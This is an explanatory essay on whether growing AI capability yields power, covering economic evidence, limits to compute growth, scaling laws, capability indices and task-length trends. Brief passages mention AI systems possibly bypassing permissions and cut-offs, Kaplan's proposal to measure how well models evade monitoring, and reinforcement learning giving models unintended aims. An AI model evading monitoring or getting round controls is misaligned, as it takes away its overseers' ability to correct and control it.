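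An agent can still have power over something it can't predict far ahead. A sailor who can't forecast next month's wind can cross an ocean by adjusting the sails every hour. A fast AI could make such corrections very often, so it might steer events that it couldn't predict. A narrow lead in forecasting can also be enough to win a contest. An electricity trader who could forecast 15 days ahead while everyone else could forecast only 10 would make a lot of money.

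Genewein and colleagues warn that their list of limits doesn't show whether particular feats are possible, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. They think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if one counts large groups of AIs, and nothing on the list would keep it there. The limits rule out a machine that can do anything, but they leave room for one that could do much more than people can.

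### Economic evidence so far

If capability quickly turned into power, we would expect to see some sign of it in the economy. In November 2026, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US economic output by about 0.3%, but that increase came from spending on AI rather than from anything AI did. The 2024 survey of working hours also suggested a small effect, with generative AI raising labour productivity by between about 0.1% and 0.9%.

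Sumner's translation project shows how quickly AI can move when the work is purely digital. The old program showed what the new one had to do, the AI could test its work without waiting for anything physical, and no regulator had to approve the result. With nearly every obstacle on Narayanan and Kapoor's list missing, the work went extremely fast. This supports part of their account, since they expect those obstacles to slow AI down. Yet the project added little to the economy directly, because the new program did much the same job as the old one.

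Small effects today are weak evidence about later ones. The formula for the drug also applies to an economy, assuming for simplicity that every kind of work is necessary and that AI can do some kinds almost instantly.

| Share of work AI can't speed up | Greatest possible increase in output |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

As long as AI can't do most of the work, even a brilliant AI adds little to the total. Most of the gain comes near the end, as the last bottlenecks disappear. This is why *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The same table supports Narayanan and Kapoor if some necessary work never speeds up, because even 10% of such work would limit growth to a factor of ten.

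Some steps are slow for reasons other than a lack of ability. A jury takes time because the law requires twelve people to agree, and a child takes years to grow up whoever teaches it. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything people can do. He thinks it could learn any task, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing the work and train the next model on the recordings. He may well be right about the tasks, but that would not remove these delays. The September 2025 guide adds that in law and some other fields, AI may help rivals fight each other harder without leaving society better off. If both sides' lawyers write ten times as many documents, the case takes no less time to decide.

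### Observations that would favour each view

Both sides expect AI to keep improving, so another record on a capability test would be little evidence about power. The delay between a new capability and its effects is better evidence. If AI systems become able to do most office work and productivity still grows at its usual one or two per cent a year for a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about diffusion. They will have been wrong if companies run almost entirely by AI start to displace ordinary ones within a year or two, even if the first such companies are small.

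The growth rate of AI's effects would also be more informative than their present size. A 0.1% contribution to output would pass 100% in ten years if it doubled every year, but would still be below 0.3% if it grew 10% a year. The two would look almost the same in official statistics for the first two years.

The prediction about forecasting is easier to test. If AI systems beat well-trained teams with ordinary software by a wide margin over many elections, people are further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor think. A draw would support their view. The test for control is whether permissions and cut-offs still hold when the AI they restrict is much more capable than the people who set them. Each year they hold is some evidence for the view, but it is weaker evidence if people keep loosening them, because an AI that already has access doesn't have to bypass them.

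Robots would affect how much physical limits constrain AI. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded forecasts from Ege Erdil and from Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. If it arrived then and daily life had barely changed by 2035, that would be the strongest evidence yet that an AI can be highly capable without having much power. If superintelligence didn't arrive in 2027, Kokotajlo's forecast would be wrong, but we would learn little about what a superintelligence could do.

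Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a 2025 footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened, meaning that AI systems helped to build better AI systems. They thought researchers were nowhere close to this and argued that it would still run into obstacles outside the laboratory. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework "unless and until" some such break with the past occurred. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

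They have also always limited their view to the foreseeable future. They consider it the most likely course for that period, without giving a probability, and say they do not know what comes after. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that AI will eventually have far more power than people do, but not that this will follow automatically once the machines are clever enough.

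## How long computing power can keep growing exponentially

Recent growth in computing power has come more from higher spending than from better chips, so how long it can last depends on budgets as well as engineering.

### Better chips and more spending

Genewein and colleagues give a growth rate of 1.5 times a year for chips, which covers the past six decades, and 2.5 times a year for spending, which covers only the past decade. If both rates lasted another ten years, compute would grow by a factor of 3.75^10, or about 550,000. Growth in chips alone would multiply it by about 58.

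Engineers might go on improving chips for decades, but spending can't grow faster than the economy for long. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. If that spending multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would equal all of present world output in about five years.

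Epoch AI's figures show that parts of the industry are growing at very different speeds. Most of the rates below come from its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The rate for capital spending comes from Epoch AI's study of the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

| Quantity | Growth each year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 54 times |
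| Capital spending of five large cloud companies | 1.7 times | 200 times |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5 times | 9,500 times |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5 times | 280,000 times |
| Compute used to train a leading model | 5 times | 9.8 million times |

The first three rates are consistent, since 1.49 × 1.7 is about 2.5. Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips because the leading developers have taken a larger share of them and run each training job for longer.

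Developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute or the length of their training runs indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in about five, after which their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI also finds that the time spent training a leading model has grown about 1.4 times a year. It expects this time to stop growing at around nine months, probably in about 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Without longer runs, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

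Developers can also make training runs larger by diverting compute from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, with the rest going to experiments and other work. In principle, OpenAI could have made those runs ten times larger without buying more chips, but it could do so only once and would have had no research compute left for experiments.

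If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve. It would still grow exponentially, doubling every 1.7 years, slightly faster than Moore's law. A millionfold increase, which takes about nine years at the recent pace of training compute, would take 35 years. For the claim that AI will *eventually* pass some level, the slowdown only means a later date, as long as chips keep improving.

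### Why chips have become harder to improve

The growth behind the figure of 1.49 was uneven. Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, using 24 kinds of chip. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The 90% confidence interval runs from 1.36 to 1.66 times a year, which would compound to a gain of between 22-fold and 160-fold over ten years.

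However, a longer comparison gives the same average. After adjusting for inflation, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore grew 37-fold in nine years, an average of 1.49-fold a year.

Engineers used to get such gains more easily. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every part of a transistor shrinks in proportion. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

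P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how many times a second it switches. Halve every length, and C and V halve while f can double. Each transistor then uses 1/2 × 1/4 × 2, or a quarter, of the power. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip is faster and gives off no more heat than before.

This "Dennard scaling" ended around 2005, because at much lower voltages transistors don't switch off properly and leak current. If the voltage stays fixed, halving every length leaves each transistor using as much power as before, so the same area of chip gives off four times the heat. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, which have stayed at a few billion cycles a second for twenty years, and put more processors side by side instead. Many programs gained little from this, but neural networks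 gained a great deal because most of their work consists of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time.

Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms. Labels such as "2 nanometre" are now brand names and don't describe the size of any part. The gate, which turns the current on and off, is still roughly 15 nanometres long, and silicon atoms sit about a quarter of a nanometre apart. If engineers could shrink everything until the gate was one atom long, it would be 60 times shorter and 3,600 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. That is about twelve more doublings, or 24 years of Moore's law. Transistors would fail well before then, because electrons tunnel through barriers only a few atoms thick.

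Stacking transistors in layers fits more on a chip without shrinking them, but heat from the inner layers has to escape through the outer ones. NVIDIA's H100 AI chip already gives off up to 700 watts from about eight square centimetres of silicon, roughly ten times as much heat per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate.

Memory speed is another constraint. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To run at full speed, it must do about 300 operations for every byte it reads. When a language model writes for a single user, the chip does only one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte number it reads from the model. That is one operation per byte, so the chip spends almost all its time waiting for data. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can use each number for all of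 them before reading the next.

Manufacturers have responded by adding faster memory and better links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its findings, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. So memory has not been holding back progress lately, but it has become expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024.

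### What Moore's law has cost

Chips have kept improving because companies put ever more people and money into improving them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew about 18-fold. Thorstad uses this finding as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

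An 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is about 7% a year, so the industry had to double its effort every decade to keep the trend going. If it had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, and research had become harder by the same fraction with each doubling of the transistor count, it would have achieved about ten doublings by 2014 instead of 21. A chip would then have had about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971, rather than a few million times as many.

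Moore's law therefore depended on the industry's spending, and it could have stopped at any point if customers had lost interest in faster chips. In 2022, Thorstad reported that many forecasters expected it to end within the decade and most of the others thought it already had. The rise in performance per dollar since then shows that chips can improve in other ways, such as through designs specialised for neural networks. But specialisation also has limits, because once a chip does little except multiply numbers for neural networks, there is not much left to remove.

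Kurzweil would reply that a new technology always takes over when the old one is exhausted. Bloom's figures don't refute that, but they imply that it depends on future research budgets as well as future inventions. A research effort that doubles every decade grows faster than the world economy normally does, so its budget eventually faces the same limit as spending on chips.

### Electricity and supply

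AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Five more years of tripling would bring OpenAI alone to about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity use of the United States. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so the expansion would cost more than $17 trillion.

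OpenAI's internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12, for example, would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, which is already slower than tripling.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that training compute could keep growing at its present rate until around 2030 without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy production. Training runs could then be about 3,000 times larger than those of early 2026. Epoch AI reports that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

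The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but that evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown may just be a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that, at least then, buyers wanted more compute than manufacturers could deliver. The slowdown therefore probably didn't come from weak demand.

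### Whether investors will keep paying

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the compute for a leading training run cost about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If the cost kept multiplying by 3.5 each year from $500 million, a single run would cost about $138 trillion after ten years, more than the world now produces in a year. Bengio and colleagues warned that companies might cut spending sharply if the investments failed to generate revenue, in which case further progress would depend more on better algorithms.

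So far the companies have not cut back. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft had lowered its planned spending by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

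Epoch AI found that the five cloud companies' capital spending was growing 70% a year, while the cash from their operations was growing only 23%. If those trends continue, spending will exceed that cash in about the third quarter of 2026. The companies are still profitable because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over many years, but to keep increasing their spending they would have to run down savings, borrow or sell shares.

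Even before the stock market fell, people disagreed about whether that is a serious limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Its main evidence was Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Lenders then put up nearly $50 billion. The borrowers were mostly separate companies that buy chips or build data centres and lease them out for Anthropic's use. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the sale or use of the chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. The largest loan, which Broadcom backed, cost 5.75% a year, while a smaller loan that lacked Broadcom's backing and ranked behind the others for repayment cost 8.5%.

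This shows that a developer can build far more than its current income could pay for, as long as lenders expect that income to grow. Broadcom's guarantees are less reassuring because Broadcom sells AI chips, so a slump that left Anthropic unable to pay would probably also hurt Broadcom when lenders were relying on it.

A similar slump began in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology shares was heading for a one-day loss of more than $2 trillion. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributed this to fears about financing, returns on AI spending and political opposition to data centres. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record. On 20 November the broader Nasdaq Composite index fell another 5.3%. NVIDIA's shares lost 14% that day and stood more than 40% below their October peak,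 and Broadcom's fell by over 10%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026).

AI shares fell again on 4 December, after the market had partly recovered. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below the company's target. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.4% but closed 7% above its 20 November level.

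Share prices are only indirect evidence about compute. A lower price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares, but it doesn't affect chips already in use, and builders will finish many of the data centres they have already started. OpenAI's revenue had also roughly doubled since February, so two flat months could be a pause. But the falls do show that investors' willingness to pay can change within weeks, whereas the argument from hardware growth depends on it lasting for decades.

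Market analysts already expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows forecast spending by the big cloud companies rising to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If chips improve 1.49 times a year, the computing power those companies buy each year would then grow between three- and fourfold from 2027 to 2030, compared with nearly 16-fold at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year. Such forecasts can be too low, and the companies raised their 2026 plans by about $80 billion between January and July.

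People who expect compute to keep growing quickly have one good answer to all this: AI could make the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI says that leading developers could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. But then the growth of compute would no longer support the other premises independently, because it would depend on AI already being capable and powerful enough to transform the economy.

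### Deliberate limits

People could also decide to stop compute from growing. In *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, Oreskovic (2026) noted that the November falls in tech stocks came two days after American voters "overwhelmingly rejected" data centres. UBS analysts quoted by Reuters estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity that the US expected to add in 2028.

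If new capacity grows 2.5-fold each year, losing 30% of one year's additions would set the industry back by less than five months, provided that growth then resumes. Companies could also build elsewhere. A permanent cap, by contrast, would stop compute from growing even as chips improved, unless the rule allowed for better chips.

Nobody has agreed to such a cap. The closest proposals concern what AI can do. In November, for example, OpenAI's leaders suggested that laboratories limit how far it may exceed human ability. As Vinge argued, rival countries would find any limit hard to maintain. But a deliberate decision to impose one is still possible, and Chalmers allows for it as one of his "defeaters".

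### How far physics would allow growth to go

Physics would end the growth even if money and politics never did. The nearest physical limit comes from present chip technology. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much calculation CMOS, the kind of circuit in nearly all current chips, could ever do with a joule of energy. It adds up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage. Its central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, processors would reach that limit 13 years after the estimate, and engineers have already made some of that gain.

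A different kind of computer could go further. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation, which is Landauer's minimum for erasing roughly 250 million bits. An operation erases far fewer bits than that. If it erased 1,000, for illustration, the chip would use about 250,000 times the minimum energy, so its efficiency could double about 18 times before reaching the limit.

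Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything, and could run every step backwards, would not be subject to it. Physicists have known since the 1970s that such "reversible" computing is possible in theory, but nobody has built a useful machine that works this way. Cooling a computer would also lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, though on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

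Energy is the other physical limit. The world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 44 doublings more. Computers on Earth could never use more than a tiny part of the Sun's output, because nearly all the energy they consume turns into heat. After six doublings of world energy use, the waste heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would warm the planet about as strongly as human activity does now. Going much further would require putting the computers in space.

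The table compares these limits with today's levels, taking AI's present power use as 30 gigawatts.

| Limit | Room above today | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on AI equals all of world output | 100 times | 7 |
| Present chip technology reaches its best efficiency | up to 200 times | 8 |
| AI uses as much energy as the whole world does now | 700 times | 9 |
| Chips reach Landauer's bound (1,000 bits erased per operation) | 250,000 times | 18 |
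| AI uses the Sun's entire output | 10^16 times | 53 |

Running computers at Landauer's bound would allow 18 more doublings of AI compute, and using all the Sun's energy would allow another 53, for a total of 71. If compute doubled every two years, 71 doublings would take about 140 years. If it doubled every 5.2 months, as the compute for leading models has done since 2020, they would take 31 years.

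Spreading to other stars would not keep computing power growing exponentially for long. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. If there is also a limit to how much a given amount of matter and energy can compute, as most physicists accept, the growth of computing power must eventually slow down.

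The first premise of the hardware argument is therefore false if it means that exponential growth continues for ever. The argument then depends on how far computing power can rise above today's level before that growth ends. A cautious estimate assumes no new chip technology and gives AI about a tenth of the world's present electricity, roughly 12 times what it uses now. With the remaining gain in efficiency, that allows about 2,000 times today's compute, or 11 doublings. Using the Sun's entire output at Landauer's bound would allow about 10^21 times today's compute. Nobody can tell from the hardware alone whether 2,000 times would be enough for AI to pass human understanding, because that depends on how much capability the extra compute adds.

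## What more compute has bought in recent AI systems

Developers can estimate quite accurately how much better a language model will get at predicting the next word of a text if they train it with more compute. Its improvement at writing programs or proving theorems is much harder to estimate.

### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and tries to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises solving problems and receives rewards for good answers. During pretraining, the model gives every possible token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error on that token, which researchers call the loss, is

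−ln p

If a model gives the right token a 50% chance, its loss on that token is 0.69. At 10%, the loss is 2.3. Researchers average the loss over text the model hasn't seen.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times the compute. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because the loss would eventually approach zero, and nobody can predict every word that people write.

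Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that allows for this:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The second term is the error from using too small a model, and the third is the error from training it on too little text. The first term, 1.69, is the error that no amount of compute can remove. For example, if a stranger's letter begins "My favourite colour is", no model can predict the next word with certainty.

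Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on nearly five times as much text. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on most tests.

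If developers split their compute optimally between model size and training text, the part of the loss above 1.69 shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Halving that part takes about 90 times the compute, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Chinchilla's loss was about 1.94, or 0.25 above the floor, so 90 times its compute would lower the loss to 1.81, and a further 90-fold increase would lower it to 1.75. With training compute growing fivefold a year, each halving takes nearly three years. The factor of 90 is uncertain. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to Hoffmann's data in 2024, their exponents implied a factor of about 50.

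The floor limits how well a model can predict text, and a model could approach it while becoming far more capable than the people who wrote the text. In an example the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2023, a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the page only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts them from the product has to factor it, which is much harder. Training on human text therefore doesn't by itself limit a model to human ability, though no one knows how far beyond that level training can take it.

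### Why loss does not fix what a model can do

A small change in loss can produce a large change in what a model gets right. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a question whose answer is T tokens long and must be entirely correct. If the avoidable loss on each token is L, the chance of a correct answer is roughly e^(−LT). For a 100-token answer, a loss of 0.05 gives a 0.7% chance of success. Halving the loss three times raises that chance to 8%, then 29%, then 54%. Someone watching only the test scores would see a large jump in ability, even though the loss has fallen steadily.

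To use the formula to predict when an ability will appear, a developer would need to know how low the loss must go before a model has that ability. Nobody knows this in advance, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with a specific ability such as finding a flaw in a web browser.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless thinks loss is the best single guide to progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI methods draw on the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He proposes that laboratories compare their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

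overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses OpenAI disclosed. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. These figures are below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 because OpenAI used different text and divides it into tokens differently.

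If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and the model that did groundbreaking mathematics gave it about 47%. It would have been hard to guess the model's mathematical ability from its ability to predict tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

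Pachocki wants laboratories to use such measurements to slow down together. They would agree on limits for loss and other measures, and none would cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

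A limit on loss would miss everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the scores Kaplan used as evidence, which come from Anthropic's combined measure of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

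Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat. A company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give a model aims its makers didn't intend. Anthropic has found evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

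OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stage of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the loss had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

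### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers track models' capability with tests, but each test soon stops being useful. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from 32% for GPT-2 to 86% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests so that it can go on rising after individual ones are full. Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They use item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, each test b has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

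score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, two units better 88%, and three units better 95%. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the known scores. The models don't all have to take every test, because the scores of a model that took both an easy test and a hard one show how far apart the two tests are in difficulty. The capability C has no maximum, even though no test score can exceed 100%.

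Epoch AI originally set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score is meaningful only relative to others. Small differences between scores may also be noise. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the index now uses a statistical method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, scores 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133 to 138.

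The best score has risen from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 now, according to Globaia. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, holds the current record, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it is above the earlier trend. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's score would have reached about 167, so Fable 5.2 is roughly half a year ahead of it.

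Progress on the index therefore sped up even though growth in training compute did not. Epoch AI estimates that the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time when leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. Steady growth in compute could not explain this if each tenfold increase always added the same number of points, so developers had found a better use for their compute. Epoch AI also warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, since most of the tests cover mathematics and programming.

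### The length of tasks AI can finish

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

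METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research idea is good.

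Tests with checkable answers may thus overstate how useful a model is at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Why the same progress looks linear and exponential

The index has risen in roughly a straight line while task length has grown exponentially, although both describe largely the same models. Fogelson and colleagues take the explanation from a simple model of long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, the AI makes a fatal mistake on each with probability ε, and the steps are independent. The longest task it can finish half the time then has about

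n = ln 2 / ε

steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length. The table follows an imaginary AI whose error rate halves every year.

| Year | Error per step | Halvings so far | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 37% | 69 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 61% | 138 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2 | 78% | 277 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 3 | 88% | 554 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 4 | 94% | 1,109 |

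The number of halvings rises linearly, the chance of finishing a fixed task levels off, and task length grows exponentially. The capability index behaves like the number of halvings because each added point multiplies a model's odds of success on a test, much as Elo points do in chess. If both recent trends are right, task length doubles about every four points on the index.

Fogelson and colleagues ask whether developers on a fixed budget will catch up with companies that spend exponentially more. Better chips and algorithms help both groups. The gap between them must eventually close on any measure with a ceiling, since both end up near it, but may last forever on a measure without one. They imagine two software engineers who use AI. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch, while the other wants to leave the AI alone for as long as possible.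 The first will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, but the second will keep gaining from larger models.

The same choice affects whether extra compute seems worth buying. Raising a system's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% means cutting its errors tenfold. If errors fall only as fast as the avoidable part of Hoffmann's loss, that takes about 3 million times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues call such progress the "march of nines". It can continue without limit, but each additional nine would take about nine years if compute grew fivefold a year.

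Actual progress has been much faster than this. By the same reasoning, task length would double each time compute grew 90-fold, which takes nearly three years. Even if algorithms also became six times as efficient every year, doubling would take about 16 months, compared with the 3.6 months that METR measured. Better pretraining alone can't account for the trend. One likely reason for the faster progress is that models now detect and correct many of their own mistakes, which reinforcement learning rewards, so a single wrong step no longer ruins the task.

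### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Ord argues that this newer way of using compute is extremely inefficient. In pretraining, a model learns from every token because it is immediately shown the correct one. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord estimates that a model gets between a thousand and a million times less information from an hour of this training than from an hour of pretraining.

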